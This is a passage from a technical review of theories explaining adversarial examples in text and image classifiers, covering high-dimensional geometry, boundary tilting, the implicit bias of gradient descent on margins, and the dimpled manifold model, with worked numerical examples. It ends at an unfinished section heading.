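Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for the reason in the geometry of high-dimensional space, where almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. Shrinking the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 0.99 once for every dimension. In the 768 dimensions of BERT's feature space, this leaves only 0.04% of the volume, so the other 99.96% lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius.

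Almost all the volume also lies near any given plane through the centre, which they call an equator. In a ball of radius 1 with $d$ dimensions, the share of the volume within $c/\sqrt{d-1}$ of such a plane is at least

$$1-\frac{2}{c}\,e^{-c^2/2}$$

for any $c \ge 1$ and $d \ge 3$. With $d = 301$ and $c = 2$, the distance is $2/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.115, and the share is $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86%. So at least 86% of the ball lies within 0.115 radii of the plane.

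This is because slices parallel to the equator shrink very fast with height. A slice at height $t$ is a ball with radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ and one dimension fewer, so its volume is $(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}$ times that of the slice at the equator. At a height of 0.2 in 301 dimensions, this factor is $0.96^{150}$, or about 0.2%. A point can be near both the surface and an equator because its length is spread over many coordinates. If each of 301 coordinates is about 0.058 in size, their squares add up to 1.

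From this, Chattopadhyay and colleagues infer that many samples lie near decision boundaries. One gap in the argument is that the surface of a cloud of samples is the outer edge of one class, not a decision boundary, and the next class may be far away. An equator is a better model of a boundary because it is flat, like a separating hyperplane, but a hyperplane through the centre of a class would mislabel half of it.

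The equator bound applies to hyperplanes at any distance from the centre of a class. If a hyperplane lies two radii from the centre of a class with 301 dimensions, at least 86% of the class lies between 1.885 and 2.115 radii from the hyperplane. High dimension therefore makes the margins within a class nearly equal without making them small. Whether they are small depends on how far the centre lies from the hyperplane, compared with the radius of the class.

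Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show that this distance can be very small. They place two classes in balls of radius 1 whose centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart, and put the boundary halfway between them. If the samples fill the balls evenly, the classifier's accuracy is at least

$$1-\tfrac12\,(1-\varepsilon^2)^{d/2},$$

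and the error under an attack that can move a sample by $\delta$ is at least

$$1-\tfrac12\,\big(1-(\delta-\varepsilon)^2\big)^{d/2}.$$

With $d = 768$, as in BERT's feature space, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, both expressions come to 98.9%. The classifier is almost always right, yet moving samples by 0.2 makes it almost always wrong. Two samples from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, so the attacker needs only a seventh of that distance. The right term of the split is about 98%. In three dimensions, the same two balls would overlap so heavily that the classifier would be right only 57% of the time.

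This is the best version of the argument from dimension. High dimension allows a classifier to be accurate with a gap so narrow that nearly every sample is vulnerable, though it does not push samples towards the boundary. Because the model has no encoder to magnify changes, Sutton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples may arise without any large stretching. They get a similar result for two half-balls that face each other across a gap, where most samples still lie near the flat faces. The calculation shows that a narrow gap is enough for accuracy, but not that training stops there. A classifier with centres four radii apart would be just as accurate and far harder to attack.

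### How much of the space real classes fill

The results for two balls also cover uneven classes, as long as the density of samples is nowhere more than $A$ times that of an even spread. The small term in each formula is then multiplied by $A$. With the numbers above, that term is 1.05%, so the guarantee is gone by the time $A$ reaches 100. A class that fills less than a hundredth of its ball must somewhere be more than 100 times as dense as an even spread, and real classes probably fill far less.

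Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much of the input space a class of images fills. They took photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures from ten image generators, and shrank each image to several resolutions. For each class they then fitted the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images varied most and least. For the seeds, the typical side of the box was 45% of the range of a pixel value at 32 × 32 pixels and only 5% at 96 × 96. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so the class fills about $0.05^{27648}$ of the space. The figures are rough, because the researchers had to flip, crop and otherwise vary their images to get enough for the calculation, but the class clearly fills a tiny fraction of the space. Theorems that assume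 evenly spread classes therefore don't apply to such images.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. For an EfficientNet trained on attacked images to make it more robust, fooling the network on 90% of the seed images took a mean squared change of up to 0.00067 per pixel value at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 0.00002 at 400 × 400. Because the larger images have 39 times as many values, the Euclidean distance barely changed, going from 2.9 to 3.2. The boundary therefore did not move closer to the images, but its distance from them became smaller relative to the size of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

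Two earlier studies estimated the highest robustness any classifier could achieve on standard image datasets, given how the images are spread. Their estimates were well above what existing classifiers achieved. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concludes that the geometry of spread-out data is not the only reason for the vulnerability, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) concludes from tighter estimates that it is not the main reason.

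Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, avoid the assumption about the data by measuring the classifier's regions. They start from an image of random noise and adjust it until an image classifier is more than 90% confident that it shows, for example, a cat. After doing this many times, they count the directions in which the resulting images vary substantially. For small colour images with 3,072 values, the confident region of an ordinary network extends in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction is close to every image, including those of dogs and aeroplanes.

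They also compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, and that random images lay farther from those regions. This supports the idea that boundaries are close to images, but the number of dimensions alone cannot explain it. In their own simplified model, the confident region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, and its expected squared distance from a random point is about

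$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is a kind of average radius. If the region has all 3,072 dimensions but a radius near zero, the formula gives 512, which is the squared distance between two random points. The region must also be large. Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar for language but have not tested it, and it is unclear how far it would carry over, since most points in embedding space correspond to no text.

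### Embedding size and attacks on film reviews

For text, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained ten LSTM classifiers on IMDB film reviews. The classifiers differed only in the number of dimensions in their word embeddings, which ranged from 100 to 1,100. The researchers then attacked each classifier with a method based on TextFooler and tested all ten on the altered reviews.

The classifiers were 91% to 95% accurate on unaltered reviews. Accuracy fell to between 22% and 33% on reviews altered to fool a classifier with the same embedding size. When the sizes differed, even by as little as 950 against 1,000 dimensions, accuracy stayed between 68% and 86%. The researchers also tested short messages from Twitter. The table gives accuracy before and under an attack at the same embedding size, and the median Euclidean distance between the embeddings of an original text and its altered version.

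| Embedding size | IMDB accuracy (%) | IMDB distance | Twitter accuracy (%) | Twitter distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 93 → 33 | 15.9 | 79.4 → 58.6 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 93 → 30 | 15.5 | 81.2 → 63.0 | 3.5 |
| 900 | 94 → 24 | 14.8 | 80.8 → 63.8 | 4.2 |
| 1,100 | 93 → 28 | 15.1 | 79.8 → 65.4 | 4.1 |

On IMDB and Twitter, accuracy under attack was no lower at 1,100 embedding dimensions than at 100, which counts against the claim that more dimensions mean more fragility. Over that range, the band around the equator that holds 86% of a ball narrows from 0.20 radii to 0.06. Accuracy under attack on IMDB was 26% at 100 dimensions and 28% at 1,100. All the IMDB results are whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 reviews, so differences of a few points mean little. On Twitter, accuracy under attack rose from 56.4% to 65.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 28% to 18%. The distances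 do not support the claim either, since they hardly change on IMDB and grow on Twitter. They are only a rough guide, because the attack swaps whole words and does not look for the shortest way to the boundary.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude instead that an attack works only on a classifier with the same embedding size as the one attacked. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it included only one classifier of each size, so the only classifier that matched the attacked one in size was the attacked one itself. Edits made against one model often fail on another for other reasons, as Jin and colleagues found with film reviews. Separating the two effects would require a second classifier with the same embedding size, say 300 dimensions, trained from a different random start. If edits made against the first also failed on the second, a mismatch in embedding size could not be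 the explanation.

The experiment is also a limited test of the hyperplane-margin explanation because it varied the embedding size but not the dimension of the feature space, where the separating hyperplane lies. On IMDB, the LSTM turned every review into a feature vector with 64 entries. On Twitter, the vector read by the last layer had 16. The 86% band extends 0.25 radii on each side of the equator in 64 dimensions and about half a radius in 16. The argument from dimension is therefore weak for these classifiers even in theory, yet the attacks on the film reviews worked well.

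The researchers also used their result to build a defence in which three or five classifiers with different embedding sizes vote on each review. These groups were 95% to 97% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews and 64% to 86% accurate on altered ones. They did about as well as a single classifier does on reviews altered to fool a different classifier. But the attack had targeted single classifiers, and an attacker could target the vote directly.

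### Boundaries that tilt towards the samples

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) explain why boundaries can run close to samples without assuming that the classes are evenly spread. Their explanation works best when the samples fill only a thin part of the space. The boundary must pass between the classes within that part, but it can tilt elsewhere, where there are no samples to mislabel, until it runs almost alongside the samples.

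Suppose that two classes have their centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that the second coordinate hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The nearest-centre classifier uses only the first coordinate, and its boundary is at distance 1 from each centre. Turning the boundary by 89° changes the score to $x_1 + 57.3\,x_2$. For a typical sample, the new term changes the score by about 0.057, too little to flip the label unless the sample was already near the old boundary. But the centre of the first class is now only 0.017 from the boundary. An attacker can move a sample at that centre across the boundary by lowering its second coordinate by about 0.0175, or 17 standard deviations, which is far outside the range of ordinary samples.

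The feature margin at (1, 0) has shrunk because the length of the weight vector has grown from 1 to 57.3 while the score gap is still 1. Adding a large weight in a direction in which samples rarely vary leaves the scores of ordinary samples nearly unchanged but shrinks all the margins.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the deviation angle, which is the angle $\delta$ between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centre classifier. To link it to the strength of adversarial examples, they reflect the centre $i$ of one class in the boundary, as in a mirror. The mirror image $m$ has the opposite score. If it coincides with the centre $j$ of the other class, an attack that reverses the score has to produce something like a real member of that class. If it stays close to $i$, a tiny change reverses the score. When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the centres,

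$$\|i-m\| = \|i-j\|\cos\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|j-m\| = \|i-j\|\sin\delta,$$

so the ratio of the two distances is $\tan\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the mirror image is the other centre, and as $\delta$ approaches 90° it approaches the original.

They also calculate that such a tilt may change few labels. If the data have a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of samples, but the typical distance from a sample to the boundary falls to about 16% of its original value. One therefore cannot tell from accuracy on ordinary samples how far a boundary has tilted.

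How much a classifier tilts depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. These linear classifiers look for the hyperplane with the widest margin and, with regularisation, allow some samples to violate it. The deviation angle was about 4° with strong regularisation and about 83° with weak regularisation. The error on new digits was lowest in between, so some tilt made the classifier more accurate than the nearest-centre rule. As regularisation weakened further, the classifier fitted chance features of the training digits, its error on new digits rose and the changes that fooled it became smaller.

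A simpler test shows how this happens. It used two classes of artificial images. The left half was noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. The researchers then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could get below an error of 2.5% on new images. The deviation angle was about 3° with regularisation and 87° without it. The unregularised classifier separated all the training images, including the noisy ones, by maximising the distance from the boundary to the closest of them, but the average distance became very small. A "maximum-margin" classifier can thus bring the boundary closer to most samples, and the smallest margin in a training set is a poor guide to the typical one.

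The evidence that deep networks behave like this is thinner. Tanay and Griffin note that the changes that fooled the tilted linear classifiers were faint and looked like noise, as they do for deep image networks. They suggest that deep networks tilt in some non-linear way because they overfit, but they did not test this hypothesis. They also found that regularisation stops working when it acts on features that do not reflect distances between the original inputs. When they rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, a regularised classifier still misclassified only 1.5% of new digits, but its deviation angle was about 90° and a change of around $10^{-18}$ could flip a label. In a text classifier, a penalty on the weights of the classification head acts on the encoder's features, so a wide margin among those features need not mean a wide margin in the text.

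A tilted boundary close to a review is harmless if no word swap or typo can move the review toward it. Rare synonyms and misspellings may well move a text in directions along which ordinary reviews hardly vary, which would make tilting a plausible explanation of why such odd edits work. Measurements on real images suggest that boundaries have many directions in which to tilt. If photographs of a class vary in about 20 of 3,072 directions, a boundary can tilt almost freely in the other 3,050 or so. The finding that real classes fill so little of their space therefore makes tilting more plausible, though it undermines the argument from evenly filled balls.

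### Directions that the last layer ignores

Zou, Su and colleagues, in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, describe a weakness in the last layer itself. Suppose the feature vector $h$ has $l$ entries and there are $m$ classes. If a direction $v$ satisfies $w_a\cdot v = 0$ for every class $a$, moving $h$ any distance along $v$ changes none of the scores or probabilities. These are $m$ equations in $l$ unknowns, so at least $l-m$ independent directions satisfy them. Zou and colleagues call these adversarial directions. The image classifiers they discuss have 1,000 classes and feature vectors with 2,048 or 4,096 entries, so they have at least 1,048 or 3,096 independent adversarial directions, respectively.

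In BERT with two classes, the 768-dimensional final representation can move in at least 768 − 2 = 766 independent directions without changing either class score. There is normally one more direction, in which both scores rise equally, and this leaves the output probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. These 767 directions are parallel to the separating hyperplane, so each class's region extends to infinity.

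Zou and colleagues conjecture that this makes adversarial examples universal. To make a text with feature vector $h$ look like one with feature vector $h'$, an attacker only has to reach some point that differs from $h'$ along ignored directions alone. They suggest that, with so many targets, an imperceptible change to the input should reach one of them for almost any pair of samples. They prove that the ignored directions exist, but they do not prove that such a change exists.

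All the acceptable points have the same scores as $h'$, so they lie on the far side of the separating hyperplane. However many directions lead to them, $h$ must move at least its feature margin to reach one. A tiny change to the text can move $h$ that far only if the margin is small or the encoder magnifies the change.

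## Why training may leave the boundary close to the data

A classifier can be accurate even when its boundary runs close to the samples, but something in training would still have to put the boundary there. However, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a well-known theorem that ordinary training moves a hyperplane towards the position with the widest possible margin.

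The theorem concerns a linear classifier that scores a sample $x$ as $w \cdot x$ and has labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Some hyperplane must separate the training samples without error. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, to which each sample adds $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ when there are two classes. This sum approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction settles, however. After $t$ steps,

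$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t).$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one that gives every training sample a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The nearest sample lies at distance $1/\|\hat{w}\|$ from the hyperplane, so the shortest vector has the widest margin.

A sample's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows. If two samples have scores of 2 and 4, the one with the lower score pulls about 7 times as hard. Once the weights have grown fivefold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. From then on, nearly all the pull comes from the samples closest to the hyperplane, which moves the hyperplane away from them.

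If the theorem described text classifiers, the feature margin would be about as wide as the encoder's features allow. It may be narrower for several reasons.

### A bias that counts as a weight

Soudry and colleagues' classifier has no bias, so its hyperplane passes through the origin. A bias $b$ can be added as the weight on an extra entry that equals 1 in every sample. As they point out, the theorem then gives the solution with the smallest $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, but the margin depends only on $\|w\|$. Training can therefore end with a smaller bias and a longer $w$, which makes the margin narrower than it could be.

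Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, hold this partly responsible for adversarial examples. The loss of margin can be severe when the feature vectors share a constant offset, meaning a direction in which the samples of both classes all have the same value. Suppose there are several such directions, perpendicular to one another, and call the shared values $\Delta_k$. Scale the trained weights so that the scores of the two closest samples from opposite classes differ by 2, and let $B$ be the bias. If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin, Nar and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the margin after training is at most

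$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}.$$

Suppose the positive class has one sample at (11, 1) and the negative class has one at (9, 1). They differ only in the first coordinate, and the best boundary is the vertical line at 10, at distance 1 from both. It has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -10$, so $\|w\|^2 + b^2 = 101$. But the second coordinate is 1 for both samples, so a weight on it works as a second bias. Splitting the −10 equally between the two gives $w = (1, -5)$ and $b = -5$, which lowers the sum to 51. The scores are still 1 and −1, so training ends here. Because the length of $w$ is now $\sqrt{26}$, the margin has dropped from 1 to $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20. An attacker can flip the first sample by raising its second coordinate by slightly more than 0.2, although that coordinate carries no information about the class. The boundary has tilted, much as in Tanay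 and Griffin's account, but without any noise in the training data.

Centring the data removes the effect. Subtracting the mean, (10, 1), moves the samples to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and training then ends at $w = (1, 0)$ with no bias and a margin of 1.

Nar and colleagues argue that margins tend to get worse as the samples occupy fewer dimensions, because the sum of squared offsets can then become large. That does not follow, since the bias changes with the offsets. Call the sum $S$. In the example the bias is $-10/(1+S)$, so the harmful term in the formula is

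$$B^2 S = \frac{100\,S}{(1+S)^2}.$$

This is largest at $S = 1$, where it equals 25. At $S = 100$ it is 0.98, and the margin recovers to 0.71, because a small weight on a large offset can replace most of the bias. The number of shared directions does not matter in itself, because $S$ is the squared distance from the origin to the flat surface that contains the samples, whatever the dimension of that surface.

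A head without a bias, such as the one Devlin and colleagues describe for BERT, may have a smaller margin. The second coordinate would have to contribute the whole −10, which gives $w = (1, -10)$ and a margin of about 0.10.

Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and examined its feature vectors, which have 84 entries. When they used gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the vectors lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, 20 of the 84 directions captured almost all the variation. They infer that the feature margin is small. Their measurement makes the effect possible but doesn't establish that real feature vectors have the necessary offsets, because vectors can fill a plane that passes through the origin,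 in which case $S$ is zero and the formula predicts no loss of margin.

They also propose a remedy, differential training, which feeds the loss with differences between samples of opposite classes:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\big(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i-y_j)}\big).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are samples from the two classes. A shared offset cancels in every difference. In the example the only difference is (2, 0), so training never changes the second weight. Nar and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this loss reaches the direction with the widest margin. One can then place the bias halfway between the classes.

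For a neural network, this loss gave a large margin among the features but not among the inputs, so its logarithm was replaced with a squared error that pulls the score difference of every pair towards 1. With 5,000 training images per class there are 25 million pairs, but a few per cent were enough to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

A network trained with differential training correctly classified 94.65% of new photographs of planes and horses, compared with 93.65% for one trained with cross-entropy. Nar and colleagues then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent, which takes many gradient steps while keeping the total change to the image below a limit. The attack succeeded with small changes against the cross-entropy network, but needed large changes to succeed on most images against the differentially trained one. The differentially trained network was about as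 robust on new images as on its training images, and a second attack gave similar results.

This result supports the bias argument less than it appears to. The two networks differed in the type of loss as well as in the treatment of offsets, and Nar and colleagues suggest that squared error leads to encoders that stretch distances less. Both attacks also follow the network's gradients, so they can miss a nearby adversarial example where the gradients are uninformative.

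### How slowly the margin widens

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls with the number of steps $t$ in proportion to $1/t$, while the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a phase in which the weight vector mostly gets longer and turns only slowly.

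Soudry and colleagues saw signs of this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. After 400 passes through the training images, the network mislabelled only 0.07% of them. Between then and pass 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights still grew from 20.3 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%.

Slow convergence alone probably does not explain very small margins. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied roughly the smallest non-linear case, a network of two units trained on two samples at −1 and 1 on a line. The best boundary lies at 0, with a margin of 1. They proved that for almost all starting weights, the gap to this margin shrinks at the rate $1/\ln t$. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a value set by the starting weights and whose denominator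 grows like $\ln t$.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this convergence prohibitively slow, which is true for anyone who needs the last per cent of the margin. But in about 90% of their successful simulated runs, the numerator settles below 1. In those runs, with their step size of 0.05, their update rules put the boundary within 0.09 of the best position after a million steps, so it has reached more than nine tenths of the margin. Larger networks may do worse, as Smorodinsky and colleagues expect, but their simulations did not include any.

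The theorem's conditions are a bigger problem for text classifiers than the slow convergence it predicts. Soudry and colleagues can apply it to a network's last layer only once the features entering that layer have stopped changing, and it requires plain gradient descent or a close variant. In one of their simulations, Adam separated the classes perfectly but had not reached the widest margin after two million passes through the training data. Devlin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning BERT with Adam for two to four passes, during which all its layers change together. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether BERT's feature margin is wide or narrow.

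The boundary also depends on the training samples. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies linear classifiers trained on samples that an attacker has shifted to do the most harm within a fixed limit. Gradient descent then turns towards the direction with the widest margin after the shift, which may differ from the direction with the widest margin on the unshifted samples.

### When a wide margin is the wrong goal

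For a linear classifier, shorter weights mean a longer distance to the boundary. In a network with a hidden layer this link can break. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with the score

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

where each term is one hidden unit, called a ReLU, that outputs zero unless its input is positive. The sign of $N(x)$ is the label.

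They build on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Put all the weights and biases of the network into one long list $\theta$. If gradient flow ever labels all training samples correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i N(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every sample } i.$$

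A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. The minimization problem resembles the earlier widest-margin problem, except that $\|\theta\|$ now measures the length of the vector of all the parameters, and a short $\theta$ doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far from the samples.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions. Each sample lies on its own axis at distance 100 from the origin, and half are positive and half negative. One network has a hidden unit for each sample, with weights pointing in the sample's direction and a bias of −1. Each unit activates on its own sample and is far from activating on any other, so moving a sample by a distance of less than 50 never flips its predicted label.

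A second network has weights half as long and no biases. It gives each sample the same score as the first, and $\|\theta\|^2$ falls from 20,004 to 10,001, so it is better by the measure that training improves. But each sample now sits exactly on the threshold of all the other units. An attacker can move a positive sample slightly towards all 5,000 negative samples at once, a total distance of 2.83. Each negative sample's unit then adds only −0.0004 to the score, but together they add −2, which changes the score from 1 to −1. As in Nar and colleagues' example, the vulnerability comes from including the bias in the length that training minimises, because the negative biases kept the other units inactive.

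Vardi and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem assumes that the $m$ training samples lie at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin in $d$ dimensions, that both classes make up a fair share of them, and that they are nearly perpendicular to one another. It also requires $m$ to be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different samples. Under these conditions, some network withstands changes of size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Yet at every stationary point, whatever the network's width, one fixed change of size about $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the classification of every training sample, with the sign of the change reversed for the negative class.

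That change depends only on the training data, so it should also work against other two-layer networks trained on the same data. TextFooler's edits to film reviews mostly failed to transfer between models, but those models had different architectures, and a word swap cannot move the input in an arbitrary direction.

Simulations suggest that the limit on the number of samples is not essential. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as $d^{1.5}$ samples. At least 92% of the samples were on the margin or within 10% of it, and a single change much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$ flipped the predicted labels of all of those. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far lower than anyone trains a text classifier to reach.

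Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new samples and large training sets. Their data come in $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They prove that the stationary points label almost all new samples correctly, but that a change of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips almost all of those labels. A robust network exists whose labels flip only under changes of more than $\sqrt{d}/8$. When the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training sample would also be accurate and robust.

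Near a given sample, the robust network's score changes only with movement along that sample's own cluster direction, whereas the trained network's score changes with movement along any of the $k$ directions.

The constants in this theorem make it hard to apply to an actual classifier. For a two-layer network on top of BERT's 768-entry feature vectors, with perpendicular clusters of radius about 1 at a distance of 28 from the origin, the assumptions allow at most two clusters. With $k = 2$, a change of $\sqrt{d/k}$ is only about 30% smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem gives a reason why training can miss robust solutions in very high dimension, but it has little bearing on networks of this size.

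### When training does find robust networks

Small changes to the network can reverse the result. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, used almost the same clustered data, with $K$ clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1, to compare two hand-built classifiers. In the first, the hidden units point towards the average of each class's cluster centres. This classifier is accurate, but an attack slightly larger than $1/\sqrt{K}$ defeats it, which is 0.10 for 100 clusters. The second has a hidden unit for every cluster and withstands attacks up to about 0.71, regardless of $K$.

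According to Min and Vidal, ordinary ReLU units learn the averages, while a unit that raises its response to a higher power learns the separate clusters. Their modified unit outputs

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

Suppose a class has six clusters and a unit's weight vector has length 1. If the unit points at the average of the six centres, its cosine with each centre is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. With $p = 1$, the ordinary ReLU, its responses to the six centres add up to 2.45, while a unit that points at one centre has a total response of 1. With $p = 3$, the total is $6 \times 0.41^3$, or 0.41, for the average direction and 1 for the single centre. Early in training, units turn towards directions that give a large total response, so the exponent affects whether they end up pointing at the average or at a single centre.

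Min and Vidal proved how robust the two hand-built classifiers are, and part of the account of how units change direction during training, using a simplified training set for the latter. They conjectured that training ends at these classifiers, and supported this with simulations using ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that in 2025 Min and Vidal proved a robustness guarantee for networks trained by gradient flow on clustered data.

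The modified units also helped on real images, though perhaps for other reasons. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, so that each digit formed a natural subclass. Networks with a higher exponent were more robust and slightly more accurate, even though their units did not learn the individual digits. Min and Vidal also merged 256 kinds of object into ten arbitrary classes and trained a small network to classify them using features from a large, fixed, pretrained image network. Higher exponents again improved both accuracy and robustness.

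### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation of how the boundary moves during training, whereas the results so far concern only where it ends up. Like Tanay and Griffin, they rely on the boundary being free to move wherever there are no samples. They model natural images as lying on a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, in pixel space.

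In the model's first phase, called clinging, the boundary moves quickly until it runs close to the whole sheet. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary bends slightly to one side of the sheet near samples of one class and to the other side near samples of the other. The bends can stay shallow because the network's score comes to change steeply perpendicular to the sheet. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. This would explain why adversarial changes to images are tiny and look like noise rather than features of the other class.

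Both phases are visible in low dimension. Shamir and colleagues trained one two-layer network on points along a line in the plane and another on points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Within a few passes through the data, the boundary lay almost along the line or sheet, and it later developed dimples around the labelled points. They also tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to a deep network's boundary. This distance dropped during the first few passes and then fluctuated without shrinking further. But it was small even before training, so in high dimension much of the closeness may have nothing to do with clinging.

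They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They then restricted attacks to directions along the sheet or perpendicular to it. The table gives the average size of a successful change as a multiple of the size needed without this restriction. The last column gives the on-sheet multiple expected for a randomly oriented boundary, about $\sqrt{n/k}$ for a $k$-dimensional sheet in $n$ dimensions.

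| Images | Sheet dimensions / all dimensions | On the sheet | Off the sheet | On the sheet, random orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 / 784 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

The boundary is closer off the sheet than along it, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. But a flat boundary unrelated to the sheet would produce multiples of about the same size, because most directions are perpendicular to a thin sheet. Only the CIFAR-10 multiple is larger than such a boundary would produce. The approximation of the sheet is also coarse. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images lie 7.88 from the originals on average, while the boundary is only about 0.3 away. These measurements fit the dimpled manifold model but don't support it over other explanations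 for a nearby boundary.

### What a test on text encoders would need

None of these studies used text. The theorems hold for linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer, and the experiments used artificial points or images. Testing the bias argument on text would be fairly easy, because it concerns only the classification head. One could freeze the encoder of a trained text classifier, collect the feature vectors of the training texts, and compute the widest margin any hyperplane could have. Comparing this with the actual head's margin would show how much of the possible margin training failed to reach. If the head has only a fifth of it, as in the example with (11, 1) and (9, 1), one could centre the feature vectors, retrain the head until its margin is close to the widest, and attack both versions with the same word swaps. Since the encoder is the same, any difference in accuracy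 under attack would come from the position of the hyperplane. If the original head already has nearly the widest margin and the attacks still succeed, the bias cannot be the cause.

To apply the cluster results to text, we would have to check whether texts form clusters. Positive reviews of comedies and of thrillers might be two clusters within one class, but the theorems also require the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular, which we would have to measure in the feature vectors. Min and Vidal's experiment with a fixed image network could be repeated directly with a text encoder and two small heads, one with ordinary units and one with modified units. The attacks would have to change words, not feature vectors.

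The dimpled manifold model is the hardest to apply to text. One could attack a text classifier after every pass through the training data and check whether the number of words an attack has to change drops early and then stays level. Separating directions on and off the sheet is harder, because an arbitrary step in embedding space usually ends at a point that corresponds to no text. A test would have to use real texts. It could compare natural paraphrases with texts containing the rare synonyms and misspellings that attacks produce, and check whether the latter cross the boundary after a shorter move in embedding space.

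## The view that the encoder magnifies small changes

A small edit can flip the predicted label of a text whose feature vector lies far from every separating hyperplane if the encoder turns the edit into a large change in that vector. If each of BERT's twelve layers doubled the distance between a review and its edited version, the two feature vectors would lie $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as far apart as the two sets of embeddings. On this view, the vulnerability comes mostly from the encoder, and moving the hyperplane would help little.

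### Many tiny changes that add up

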